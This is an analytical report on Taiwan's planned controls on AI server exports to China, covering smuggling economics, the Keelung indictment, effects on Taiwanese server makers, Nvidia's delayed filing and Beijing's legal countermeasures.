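The Keelung indictment is a check on the lower quotes. Adding the alleged gain of about $287,000 per server to a factory price of $550,000 gives an implied sale price of about $837,000, or 5.6 million yuan, which is within the range for April.

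A server in stock costs far more than one on order because customs officers may seize an ordered server on the way, or the seller may break the contract. *Caijing*'s broker gave the example of a server sold in advance for 7 million yuan whose price rises to 13 million by delivery day. After paying a 30% penalty of 2.1 million yuan, the seller would still make 3.9 million more by selling it to someone else.

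Enforcement seems to be one cause of the rise. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) reported in June that the price of servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. Buyers also turned to graphics cards made for video games.

### Would the penalties deter a smuggler?

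Suppose that a dealer in Taipei buys eight B300 servers and ships them to Shenzhen. If customs officers seize them, the dealer loses the goods and pays the maximum fine under the planned law, NT$3 million or about $92,500. The expected gain is then:

Expected gain = N × [(1 − p) × P − C] − p × F

N is the number of servers, P the price of each in China, C the $550,000 cost of each, p the chance of seizure and F the fine. The table uses Epoch AI's median detection rate, 25%, for p. That is probably too high, because the rate includes smuggling discovered only after the goods have arrived. The calculation leaves out freight, import tax and payments to helpers.

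| Price per server in China | Profit if all eight arrive | Expected gain without a fine | Expected gain with the fine | Chance of seizure at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $837,000 (implied by Keelung) | $2.30 million | $622,000 | $599,000 | 34% |
| $1.5 million (September, on order) | $7.60 million | $4.60 million | $4.58 million | 63% |
| $2.5 million (October, in stock) | $15.60 million | $10.60 million | $10.58 million | 78% |

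The fine reduces the expected gain by only about $23,000 in each row. Losing the servers costs $4.4 million, 48 times the fine, so better inspections would deter this dealer far more than a moderately higher fine.

Sometimes the dealer does not bear even that loss. The Keelung prosecutors say that Chinese companies paid for the servers. If a buyer pays in advance and cannot get the money back, the dealer risks only the fine. In that case, at the Keelung margin, smuggling remains profitable until the chance of seizure reaches 96%. Taiwan's Criminal Code lets courts confiscate the proceeds of a crime and raise a fine above its maximum if the offender gained more than the maximum, but investigators first have to trace the gain.

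A dealer cannot pass a prison sentence on to the buyer, and how much it deters each person depends on what that person stands to earn. Suppose one participant in four goes to prison for three years, making the expected sentence nine months. An organiser who expects to earn $10.6 million from the shipment would have to value a year of freedom at more than $14 million to be deterred. For a sales manager paid $50,000 to approve false papers, the threshold is about $67,000, and a manager at Nvidia or Super Micro also has a career to lose. The prospect of prison should therefore deter organisers less than insiders and customs brokers, whose help is hard to do without in arranging a large order.

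Participants who forge documents already face up to five years in prison, so the planned law would work mainly by making convictions easier. If the law raised the chance of prison from one in four to one in two, the sales manager's figure would fall to about $33,000.

However, enforcement that let fewer servers through would also raise their price, and with it the reward for anyone still willing to smuggle them. At six times the factory price, smuggling is profitable unless the authorities seize more than about 83% of shipments.

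### Substitutes for smuggled servers

A cut in smuggling would reduce China's computing power by a smaller percentage than it reduced smuggling, because most of that power comes from other sources. If smuggled chips provide a third of the total, as Epoch AI's median implies, halving smuggling would reduce China's computing power by about 17%, or 8% if buyers replaced half of what they lost. Smuggled chips make up a smaller share if the total includes servers that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that broader total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic chips and remote access. Zakaria's figure of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 16% of that total.

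Renting is the closest substitute for smuggling, since the customer can use the same Nvidia chips without moving them. Renting doesn't require a fast connection either. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. The US licence rule of November 2026 may push some customers from renting back to smuggling. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that GPU Mart, a reseller, attributed a surge in B300 sales to the rule, though a reseller has an interest in making demand look strong.

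Chinese chips are easier to obtain legally, but they are scarce. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated performance, though it cautions that real performance may differ. Yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei therefore could not quickly make up for a large loss of smuggled chips.

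Licensed imports could replace far more. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule on Nvidia's H200 could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so a million of them would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. But those imports had stalled by late 2026.

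## Company disclosures and share prices: effects on Taiwanese server makers

Taiwan's planned controls would stop almost no lawful sales by its server makers, because the United States already refuses nearly all licences to ship advanced AI servers from Taiwan to China. The disruption companies had reported by early December 2026 came mainly from the US licence rule of 19 November, which delayed sales to Southeast Asia. Taiwanese share prices fell much further than those delays can explain, in a wider sell-off of AI stocks that Nvidia's troubles made worse.

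### Which companies are exposed

Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wistron's subsidiary Wiwynn are contract manufacturers that depend on a few very large customers, and they build AI servers largely for American cloud companies. The US rule exempts buyers with an American headquarters from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports, so Quanta could still send servers to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, as long as Nvidia released the chips.

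Server brands such as Asus and Gigabyte sell to more customers, and to smaller ones, including data-centre operators in Southeast Asia that do not qualify for the exemption. The brands are probably also more useful to smugglers, because a dealer can order ten servers from a brand or its distributor, whereas Foxconn would be unlikely to set up a production run for such a small order.

According to 商傳媒, Southeast Asia makes up 20% to 25% of Gigabyte's server business. It gives no regional share for the contract manufacturers.

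| Company | Place in the chain | Position reported by 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Contract manufacturers | Assessing how the new licence requirements affect supply and delivery times |
| Compal | Contract manufacturer | Operations normal; calls reports of disruption untrue |
| Pegatron | Contract manufacturer | Server business expected to grow in 2027 |
| Asus | Server brand | Deliveries continue under the applicable rules |
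| Gigabyte | Server brand | Some Southeast Asian orders on hold until licences arrive |
| Super Micro | American server brand with a plant in Taiwan | Told Southeast Asian buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship |

Distributors and dealers are in the weakest position, because they can sell Nvidia's best chips only while Nvidia accepts them and their customers. In July 2026 Nvidia removed more than half of the Asian customers it had authorised to buy its advanced chips, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026). This was a private company's decision, made two months after the first detentions in the Keelung case and three months before Taiwan announced its plan.

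Nvidia also depends heavily on Taiwan. Customers headquartered there provided $30.3 billion, or 26%, of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October, according to a Taipei Times figure cited in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Licensed chips sold to China provided 2%. Most of the Taiwanese customers build Nvidia's products into machines for someone else, so their share of revenue doesn't show where the servers end up.

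### What a permit would cost an honest company

Once AI servers are on Taiwan's control list, exporters will need permits for most destinations, not only for China. The exporter has to pay for the server while it waits. With a factory price of $550,000, an assumed interest rate of 6% and one three-week check on a doubtful buyer, the cost is:

$550,000 × 6% × 21 ÷ 365 ≈ $1,900

This is only 0.35% of the server's price, but contract manufacturers have thin margins. One that earns 3% on its sales would lose more than a tenth of its profit on that server. The three days an ordinary application takes would cost under $500.

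Few shipments should face the longer delay. American cloud companies buy most of what the big contract manufacturers build, and the apparent permit waiver for the United States and Japan could cover many of those servers. The burden would be greater for a brand that sells small lots to new customers in many countries. Such a brand also deals with more of the buyers that officials would want to check.

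### Gigabyte's paused orders and the rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte paused some Southeast Asian server orders after the US rule took effect, but said overall demand had not weakened. It promised to help customers apply for American licences and to ship only after approval. It expected to avoid any effect on inventory or results by changing the order of its shipments, and still forecast strong growth for 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達GB300遭爆流入中國！彭博點名技嘉 公司深夜發重訊澄清出貨流向*.

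Whether that forecast is realistic depends on how many of the delayed servers Gigabyte can sell elsewhere:

Lost share of server revenue = region's share × part of orders on hold × part that finds no other buyer

If half of the region's orders are on hold and the region provides 25% of server revenue, Gigabyte loses 12.5% of that revenue while the pause lasts, assuming no one else buys the machines. If other customers buy four-fifths of them, the loss is 2.5%. A shortage makes the second case more likely. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026) cites a forecast by Kinpo Group president Rock Hsu that AI servers will remain in short supply for one to two years. Compal belongs to Kinpo Group, so Hsu has a commercial interest in the forecast, but prices in Shenzhen also suggest that buyers are not hard to find.

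Gigabyte had a second problem at the same time. In late November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia racks in a Shanghai data centre and used them as collateral for loans from local lenders. One rack was a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 chips of the same generation as the B300, the same number as in nine ordinary B300 servers. According to Newtalk新聞, Bloomberg traced this rack to Gigabyte through its serial number and a public warranty database.

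In a stock exchange filing on 29 November, Gigabyte said the serial number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia at the end of 2025 with an export permit. The next day it told reporters that it was comparing its records with customs documents and had asked the customer for proof of where the rack was. It could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. The company presented itself as a victim, and DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) describes the permit as American.

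An American licence for that sale would be unusual, because most sales to Malaysia did not yet need one in late 2025. Gigabyte may have applied out of caution, or the buyer may have been Chinese-owned. The permit may also have been Taiwanese or Malaysian and misreported as American.

If Bloomberg and Gigabyte are both right, some government approved the sale and the rack still went to China. Taiwan's planned permits would have the same problem. An official can check who owns the buyer and read its end-use statement, but neither prevents the buyer from reselling the rack a month later.

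### Who needs the permit when one firm builds and another sells

Suppose a brand in Taipei orders 20 B300 servers from a contract manufacturer and sells them to a local distributor. The distributor sells them to a hosting company in Penang, and a freight forwarder takes them to the airport.

Taiwanese law requires the exporter to obtain a permit. In this chain, the exporter is the distributor, which must also submit the buyer's end-use assurance. The manufacturer and the brand have only sold goods inside Taiwan. If the brand instead asks the manufacturer to ship the servers directly from the factory to Penang, one of those two companies becomes the exporter, and their contract normally determines which one signs the customs declaration.

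This leaves a gap in the checks because the distributor or dealer who applies for the permit may be a small company little known outside the trade, while the brand and Nvidia hold most of the information about the order. In the Keelung case, Super Micro sold its servers to Flying Tiger within Taiwan, so Super Micro would have needed no Taiwanese permit even under the planned controls. Flying Tiger, which the alleged smugglers ran, would have needed a permit for each export.

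American law spreads responsibility more widely, forbidding people to sell, transport, finance or service controlled goods if they know that a violation has happened or is about to. The manufacturer, brand, distributor and forwarder can all be liable if they know that the servers are going to Shenzhen. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. For ten B300 servers at the factory price, the limit would be $11 million, about 119 times the maximum fine in Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. US officials can also bar a company from receiving American technology, which would close most AI server businesses.

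Companies also have contractual remedies. Gigabyte said it would hold its Malaysian customer responsible and stop supplying it if the customer broke the contract by moving the rack. The Keelung order came with a ban on resale. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and a company that wins a lawsuit against a shell company may be unable to collect damages. It also has to discover the breach itself, without the power to search premises.

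Making unauthorized exports a crime in Taiwan would therefore add little to the penalties Asus and Quanta already risk from the US government. It would matter more to dealers and brokers with no business in the United States, whom American prosecutors can charge but cannot easily arrest. Taiwanese prosecutors could pursue them without first finding a forged document.

For a large company, the more serious new risk is that its own staff will break the law. One employee's offence could bring a suspension of trading as well as a fine, as the rules that applied to Gigabyte's subsidiary GigaIPC already allow. The economy ministry held 18 compliance sessions in 2026, according to Stan. These sessions make it harder for companies to claim they did not know the rules, but attendance does not prove that a company's checks work. Super Micro and Nvidia both had detailed procedures when the Keelung dealers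 placed their order.

### Nvidia's filing and the reported pause

On 4 December Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its quarterly report on time. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), the company had not missed such a deadline since 2006, and three days earlier its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had still expected to meet this one.

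The notice mostly concerns the conduct of Nvidia's management. Senior managers had failed to disclose personal relationships as company policy required, and Nvidia concluded that its controls over financial reporting had material weaknesses. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, a board investigation, open since 8 November, is also checking for breaches of export control rules. The investigation covers Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and the relationship between Nvidia's former sales chief and a former sales leader at Super Micro.

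In the notice's one sentence about Taiwan, Nvidia said it was "re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules, as quoted in Morningstar's *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments* (2026). It was also examining any effects on its accounts. A company that finds an unlawful sale may have to record a liability for penalties or reconsider how it booked the revenue. The notice lists fines as a possible consequence of any export violation, but Nvidia said the weaknesses in its controls had not caused errors in its past financial statements.

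Press reports differ on what kind of shipments these are. *Leitbörsen in Asien schließen überwiegend im Minus* (2026), in the Austrian business magazine trend, refers to deliveries "to" Taiwan, and EconoTimes to shipments "involving" it. Nvidia's phrase, "in Taiwan", fits sales like the one to Flying Tiger, which took place entirely on the island. It could also cover chips that Nvidia supplied to contract manufacturers there, which would be a far larger amount.

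The 130 servers in the Keelung order cost $71.5 million at the factory price. That is less than 0.25% of what Taiwanese customers paid Nvidia in one quarter, and Nvidia received only part of it. A review limited to such orders could hardly affect Nvidia's reported revenue. Nvidia had until 9 December to file the full report, which may include more detail.

The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews summarised the foreign coverage in *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨！* (2026), reporting that the companies included Compal and Asus, that the request was a response to the latest American export controls, and that even approved orders had to be reviewed again.

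Both companies answered on Sunday 6 December. Asus said that its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said that reports of disruption to its server business were untrue. These statements deserve some weight because a listed company risks penalties if it misleads investors in an exchange filing. But in the replies as EconoTimes and Stan report them, neither company denies that Nvidia made the request. Asus could hold back orders for Malaysia and still truthfully say that its deliveries continued under the rules. Compal's denial is harder to reconcile with a broad pause, but it would be consistent with a pause that affected few of its orders.

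The request may also have extended an earlier one. Nvidia had told partners in November to stop shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and taking a second look at approved orders would have been a natural next step.

### What share prices show

Taiwan's main share index, the Taiex, fell on all three occasions when investors might have reacted to export controls, but other news could also have moved it each time. The closing levels below are taken or calculated from figures in Phillips (2026), *Taiwan Stock Market Falls 6.2% to Cap Its Worst Week Since 1991*, and 周 and 李 (2026), *台股7日创史上第四大单日跌点*. The September level is an estimate based on Morningstar's statement that the index had lost about 18% in the quarter.

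| Date in 2026 | Taiex close | Change from the row above | News in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | about 48,100 | – | – |
| 13 November | 43,675 | −9% | Taiwan's announcement; an Asian sell-off on 6 November; Huang's resignation |
| 16 November | about 41,040 | −6.0% | Further falls in Asian chip stocks |
| 19 November | 38,427 | −6.4% | US rule announced and in effect |
| 20 November | 36,033 | −6.2% | Fall in AMD and other US technology stocks |
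| 4 December | 40,963 | +13.7% | Huang's return; halt in Southeast Asia; Gigabyte's rack |
| 7 December | 38,886 | −5.1% | Nvidia's filing; reported pause; ministry's statement |

The 9% fall in the first interval is weak evidence that investors reacted to Taiwan's plan. Asian markets fell together on 6 November, and a Taiwanese permit rule cannot explain the 8.5% drop in South Korea's index that day. Investors had also known about the idea since June, when The Business Times (*Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026) and other papers carried Bloomberg's report. They would already have taken it into account by 16 October, so even a costly plan might have moved prices very little that day.

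The index next fell on Monday 16 November, losing 6.03%, according to News Made Clear's *Taiwan shares fall 6% as Asian chip stocks come under pressure* (2026). Trading in Taipei had ended before officials in Washington started work on the day they announced the new rule, so investors could not have been reacting to its published text. They could have been reacting to Huang's departure four days earlier or to rumours of tighter controls.

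For the rest of that week, the US rule is a more plausible cause. The Taiex lost 17.5% over the week, compared with 7.9% for South Korea's index and 7.7% for Japan's. By Thursday Taiwan was down 12% and South Korea only about 3%, and on Friday the two fell by similar amounts. Something was affecting Taiwan in particular, and its dependence on Nvidia is the obvious candidate, but daily prices don't show how much of the fall came from the rule and how much from the scandal around Huang. Friday's drop had at least one American cause, a 7.7% fall in AMD after a short seller published a report on the company.

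In the following two weeks, from 20 November to 4 December, the Taiex rose 13.7%, even though Nvidia halted shipments to Southeast Asia during that time. This suggests that investors did not expect the US rule to do lasting damage to Taiwanese server makers, although Huang's reinstatement on 23 November and a rally after Taiwan's local elections probably also contributed to the rise.

Gigabyte's share price on 30 November is clearer evidence because it moved against the market, falling as much as 6.8% that morning while other Taiwanese shares were recovering strongly. The fall followed Bloomberg's report and Gigabyte's reply. Investors were also asking how the US rule would affect orders, but that rule was 11 days old and applied to Gigabyte's competitors as well. Most of the fall therefore seems to reflect the risk to an individual company when its product turns up in China.

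### The fall of 7 December

The Taiex fell 2,077 points on Monday, the first trading day after Nvidia's filing, its fourth-largest one-day points fall on record. Nvidia's shares had already fallen 7.8% in New York on Friday 4 December, two days before Taiwan's ministry confirmed that it was reviewing wider controls. That order of events makes Nvidia's troubles a likelier cause of the Taiex's fall than Taiwan's plan, though the ministry's statement may have added to investors' worry.

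The pattern across companies supports this reading. TSMC fell 5.3%, and Delta Electronics, which makes power supplies, fell by the daily limit of 10%. During the morning, Unimicron and Nan Ya Printed Circuit Board, which make circuit boards and chip substrates, and the chip-testing company King Yuan Electronics were each down more than 9%. None of these firms would normally export finished AI servers, so a law against unlicensed server exports would barely affect them directly, but they would all suffer if Nvidia sold fewer chips.

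Food companies' shares fell only 0.2% and builders' 0.7%, so investors were selling some sectors more than others. But plastics and chemicals shares fell 5.8%, more than those of electronics and machinery makers. Nan Ya Plastics, which owns most of Nan Ya Printed Circuit Board, may explain part of that drop, but general nervousness must have played a role.

Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at Saxo Markets, told Dow Jones that the Nvidia affair was turning from a risk for one company into a risk for the supply chain. Chanana mentioned stricter export limits, late deliveries, higher interest rates and doubts about AI spending. Trend instead emphasised investors' fear of circular financing, in which AI companies invest in one another and use the money to buy one another's products. Free Press Journal's *Taiwan Stock Market Crashes 5% As Nvidia Reviews Chip Shipments* adds a lower forecast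 for the growth of AI server shipments in 2027. Of these explanations, only the fear of stricter export limits could include the Taiwanese plan, and Chanana raised it in connection with Nvidia's review.

### Orders and monthly revenue

Companies' decisions about orders are easier to explain than share price movements, because the companies or their customers often give a reason. Besides Gigabyte, at least two of Nvidia's server partners stopped shipments to Southeast Asian customers after the US announcement. One of them also stopped taking orders from new customers in the region, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in 品傳媒's *黃仁勳風暴燒到東南亞！美晶片出口新規11/19上路 台系伺服器廠暫停出貨、三件事要注意* (2026). The same article reports that some Taiwanese server makers were checking customers and delivery addresses more closely, and that some had stopped accepting orders from small, unfamiliar buyers.

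| Change | Most likely cause | Reason for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cuts its list of Asian buyers, July | Nvidia's own decision | Earlier than both governments' announcements |
| Gigabyte and other partners pause Southeast Asian orders, November | US rule | Gigabyte is waiting for American licences |
| Some brands refuse unfamiliar small buyers, November | Mainly the US rule and the scandal around Nvidia | Companies feared being drawn in; Taiwan's prosecutions may also have contributed |
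| Reported review of approved orders, December | US rule and Nvidia's internal review | NOWnews cites the rule; Nvidia disclosed the review |

None of these changes can be attributed to the Taiwanese plan alone. Brands that refuse unknown small customers may still help prevent unauthorized exports, because they make it harder to split a large order into lots too small for a site visit, but they also turn away honest start-ups.

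Revenue figures will take longer to show any effect. Listed companies in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, by the tenth of the following month. October's figures include only two weeks after the economy minister's announcement and end before the US rule. November's, due by 10 December, include 12 days under the rule. Even if Gigabyte had shipped nothing to Southeast Asia from 19 November and found no other buyers, its server revenue for the month would have fallen by only about 8% to 10%:

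20% to 25% × 12 ÷ 30 = 8% to 10%

A few large racks that leave the factory on 1 December instead of 30 November can change a month's revenue by as much. Companies will report revenue for December, the first full month under the US rule, by 10 January 2027, but a fall could equally mean that Nvidia released fewer chips.

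## Reactions from Beijing and the policy debate in Taiwan

Beijing condemned Taiwan's planned controls in June 2026 and again in November, but announced no countermeasure either time. Two Chinese decrees from April 2026 give Beijing new ways to punish companies that obey American export rules, although one is a poor fit for Taiwan's own laws. The known disagreement in Taiwan is mostly about how closely to follow Washington.

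### What Chinese officials said

China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles relations with the island, commented first. On 17 June a journalist asked its spokesperson, Chen Binhua, about reports that Taiwan might make unauthorised AI chip exports a crime. Chen said that, if true, they showed Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). The Chinese transcript, in 环球网's *台当局考虑对向大陆销售AI芯片实施严厉管制？* (2026), uses a harsher word than "recklessly", closer to "deranged".

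The closest thing to a direct reply to the October announcement came 19 days later, on 4 November, when another spokesperson for the office, Zhu Fenglian, was asked about recent Taiwanese statements on tighter controls for advanced chips. Zhu said that such moves obstruct normal business and that attempts to contain China's technology would never succeed, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). The article adds that China's computing power for AI grew 146% in the year to September. It gives no breakdown by chip type, so the growth may include smuggled Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones.

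Chen and Zhu both argued that the controls would hurt Taiwan more than China and encouraged Taiwanese companies to do more business with the mainland. This gives Beijing a reason not to punish a Taiwanese server maker, since doing so would discourage the investment it says it wants.

China's foreign and commerce ministries have criticised American chip controls in similar terms. On 17 November the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the new US licence rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to 凤凰网's *外交部回应美国升级芯片出口管制* (2026). In June the commerce ministry urged Washington to end its "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). It is unclear whether either ministry responded to Taiwan's October plan.

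### What Beijing did after earlier Taiwanese controls

When Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US", the Taipei Times reported. On 9 July China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese entities.

The ministry's stated reason for this ban was that the eight organizations had helped pro-independence forces prepare for war. The targets fit that reason, since they include Taiwan's main weapons research institute, an aircraft manufacturer and several shipbuilders, but none of the big chip or server companies. 华侨网's *向美递投名状！* (2026), an article hostile to Taiwan's government, instead presents the ban as a response to the blacklist. Beijing may have wanted to retaliate over Huawei without harming an industry it depends on, or the timing may have been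 a coincidence.

The other precedent, which involved no Chinese buyers, was Taiwan's 2025 restriction on chip exports to South Africa. Taiwan imposed it in a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there and reversed the decision two days later. Beijing criticised Taiwan, but Bloomberg mentioned no countermeasure in its account.

| Event | Chinese words | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
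| Taiwan blacklists Huawei and SMIC, June 2025 | Foreign ministry condemns the DPP | Export ban on eight Taiwanese entities in July, officially for military reasons |
| Taiwan briefly restricts chips for South Africa, 2025 | Criticism | None reported |
| Reports of the planned AI chip controls, June 2026 | Taiwan Affairs Office condemns the DPP | None announced |
| Taiwan's statements on tighter controls, autumn 2026 | Taiwan Affairs Office condemns the DPP | None announced |
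| US licence rule, November 2026 | Foreign ministry promises "necessary measures" | None specified in the statement |

### The April 2026 rules

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 834 on supply chains on 7 April 2026 and Decree 835 on foreign laws six days later. Both took effect at once. Decree 835 is aimed at foreign laws that, in Beijing's view, improperly regulate conduct outside the country that made them. Its main steps, according to the text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) and the law firm analysis in Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), are these:

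1. The justice ministry decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, the link between the conduct and the country regulating it, and any harm to China's interests.
2. If it finds the measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The ministry may announce the finding publicly.
3. Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can ask for permission to comply anyway.
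4. Officials can order a company or person to stop complying. They can also put foreigners on a "malicious entity list", which can lead to frozen assets, trade bans and refused visas.
5. Chinese companies that lose money can sue whoever complied. The official summary on gov.cn promises government support for such lawsuits.

The US foreign direct product rule is an obvious candidate for such a finding because it regulates shipments from Taiwan to China based on the American technology used to make the goods.

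Decree 834 lets officials investigate foreign companies that break off normal transactions with Chinese partners or threaten serious damage to China's supply chains, without requiring a finding about a foreign law. In June the commerce ministry added a procedure for these investigations. *商务部发布产业链供应链安全调查办法* (2026), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explains that a Chinese company can apply for an investigation or the ministry can start one itself. Investigations have no fixed time limit, and the ministry can rule against a company that does not take part.

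It is less clear whether these rules cover compliance with Taiwan's own law. Decree 835 concerns measures by a "foreign state", and Beijing insists that Taiwan is not one. A company that refuses an order because of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act may therefore be harder to punish under that decree than one that cites American rules. However, Han Kun's *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (2026) points out that the decree also covers people and organisations outside China that help to carry out a foreign measure. Beijing could argue that a Taiwanese rule modelled on the American one helps to carry out the American measure. It could also repeat the export ban of July 2025, which relied on neither decree.

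Lawyers differ on how large the practical risk is. Debevoise notes that China has used its earlier powers relatively rarely. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) emphasises the trend, reporting that Beijing added 67 names to its "unreliable entity list" in 2025, up from three in 2024, and that one lawsuit over compliance with foreign sanctions settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $15 million). Both descriptions are fair, since 67 is a steep rise but still a tiny share of the foreign companies that obey US export rules.

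Beijing has also gone beyond threats since April. The commerce ministry issued its first order blocking US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* reports that in August the justice ministry declared some European Union measures in subsidy investigations unlawful under that decree.

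The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of the rules' "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to South China Morning Post's *How China is reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*. That discretion also lets Beijing hold back. Officials can keep designations in reserve without disturbing current diplomacy, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* (2026).

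### A cancelled order

Suppose a server brand in Taipei agrees to sell ten B300 servers to a hosting company in Penang for $5.5 million. Before the servers leave Taiwan, the brand learns that the buyer belongs to a cloud company in Shanghai, which intends to move them there. The brand cancels the order, and a Taiwanese engineer in its Shanghai office tells the cloud company that American and Taiwanese export rules forbid the sale.

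| | If the brand ships the servers | If it cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Civil penalty of up to $11 million; possible loss of access to American technology | No penalty |
| Taiwan, once the planned law is in force | Up to five years in prison for those responsible; fine of up to NT$3 million; suspension of trading | No penalty |
| China | No penalty | Possible lawsuit, investigation or trade ban |

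In China, the cloud company could ask the justice ministry to examine the American rule and the commerce ministry to investigate the brand. It could also sue. If it had to buy the servers in Shenzhen at October's price of about $2.5 million each, it might claim the difference:

10 × ($2.5 million − $0.55 million) = $19.5 million

The claim exceeds the largest American civil penalty for the same order, though a Chinese court might well award less. The brand would probably still cancel the order, because losing American technology would shut down its AI server business, while a Chinese penalty would follow only if officials or the customer chose to act.

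At a seminar in Taipei, Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that Taiwanese engineers based in places such as Shanghai could face a higher risk of enforcement and exit restrictions, 商傳媒 reported. An engineer who passed on one cancellation would probably not face an exit ban, because Debevoise reads Decree 834 as reserving the ban for people in China who disobey a countermeasure already in place. That could happen if officials forbade Chinese companies and their staff to deal with a brand's head office and the engineer kept working for it. Under Decree 835, officials could instead expel the engineer from China if they listed the engineer for helping to carry out a foreign measure. Morgan Lewis adds that the decree mentions possible criminal liability.

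The brand can reduce these risks but not remove them. It can make and announce the decision in Taipei without involving its Shanghai staff. Its Shanghai subsidiary can apply for permission to comply with the American rule. Debevoise also advises companies to revise contract clauses that name foreign sanctions as grounds for termination. The brand could instead make delivery conditional on Nvidia supplying the chips, which Nvidia would refuse to do for this order anyway.

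### The trade truce and its January deadline

The trade truce between the United States and China is due to expire on 10 January 2027, and rules on critical minerals lapse on 27 January, according to 商傳媒. Beijing has a reason to avoid a new dispute over chips while the truce lasts, but it would have less to lose if the truce ended. Guo complained in November that the US licence rule departed from the two governments' consensus, so Beijing may bring up chip controls in talks on extending the truce.

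Washington could also tighten export controls to gain leverage, or relax them as part of a deal, as it did when Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 after meeting Xi Jinping.

Taiwan's new controls are unlikely to be in force by the deadline. If the economic ministry had published a draft on 7 December, its usual 60-day comment period would have run until 5 February. One advantage of the delay is that Taiwan can see what Washington and Beijing agree on before deciding which shipments to criminalize. Otherwise, it might threaten exporters with prison for selling a chip that the United States had just agreed to license.

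### How closely should Taiwan follow Washington?

The Taiwanese government defends the controls on grounds of trade, security and enforcement. Taiwan made commitments on export controls in the agreement that lowered its American tariff, and it could lose much more by breaking them than by giving up illicit sales. The 74 servers that reached China in the Keelung case cost about $41 million at the factory price, less than 0.2% of the value of the data-processing machines that Taiwan exports in an average month. Washington has also warned that it may penalise governments that tolerate evasion.

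The security argument is that China's military threatens Taiwan more directly than it does the United States. Reports of the indictment do not name the buyers of the Keelung servers, so nobody has shown that the servers reached the military. This could count against the security argument, but it is also a reason to control sales to the whole country, because a seller who cannot identify the end user cannot rule out the military.

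The government can point out that US law did not stop the 16 servers that went directly from Taiwan to China, and that only Taiwanese officers could have stopped them.

Beijing's main objection is that the DPP is sacrificing Taiwan's chip industry to please Washington. A mainland expert in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) predicted that Taiwan would turn from a "high-tech island" into a "hollowed-out island". That prediction fits the relocation of factories better than the planned controls, which would stop few lawful sales. 东南网's *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台”* (2026) reports that Zhu made the same accusation on 2 December about TSMC's reported plan to invest $22.6 billion in Texas. That investment does not depend on whether smuggling servers to Shenzhen is a crime.

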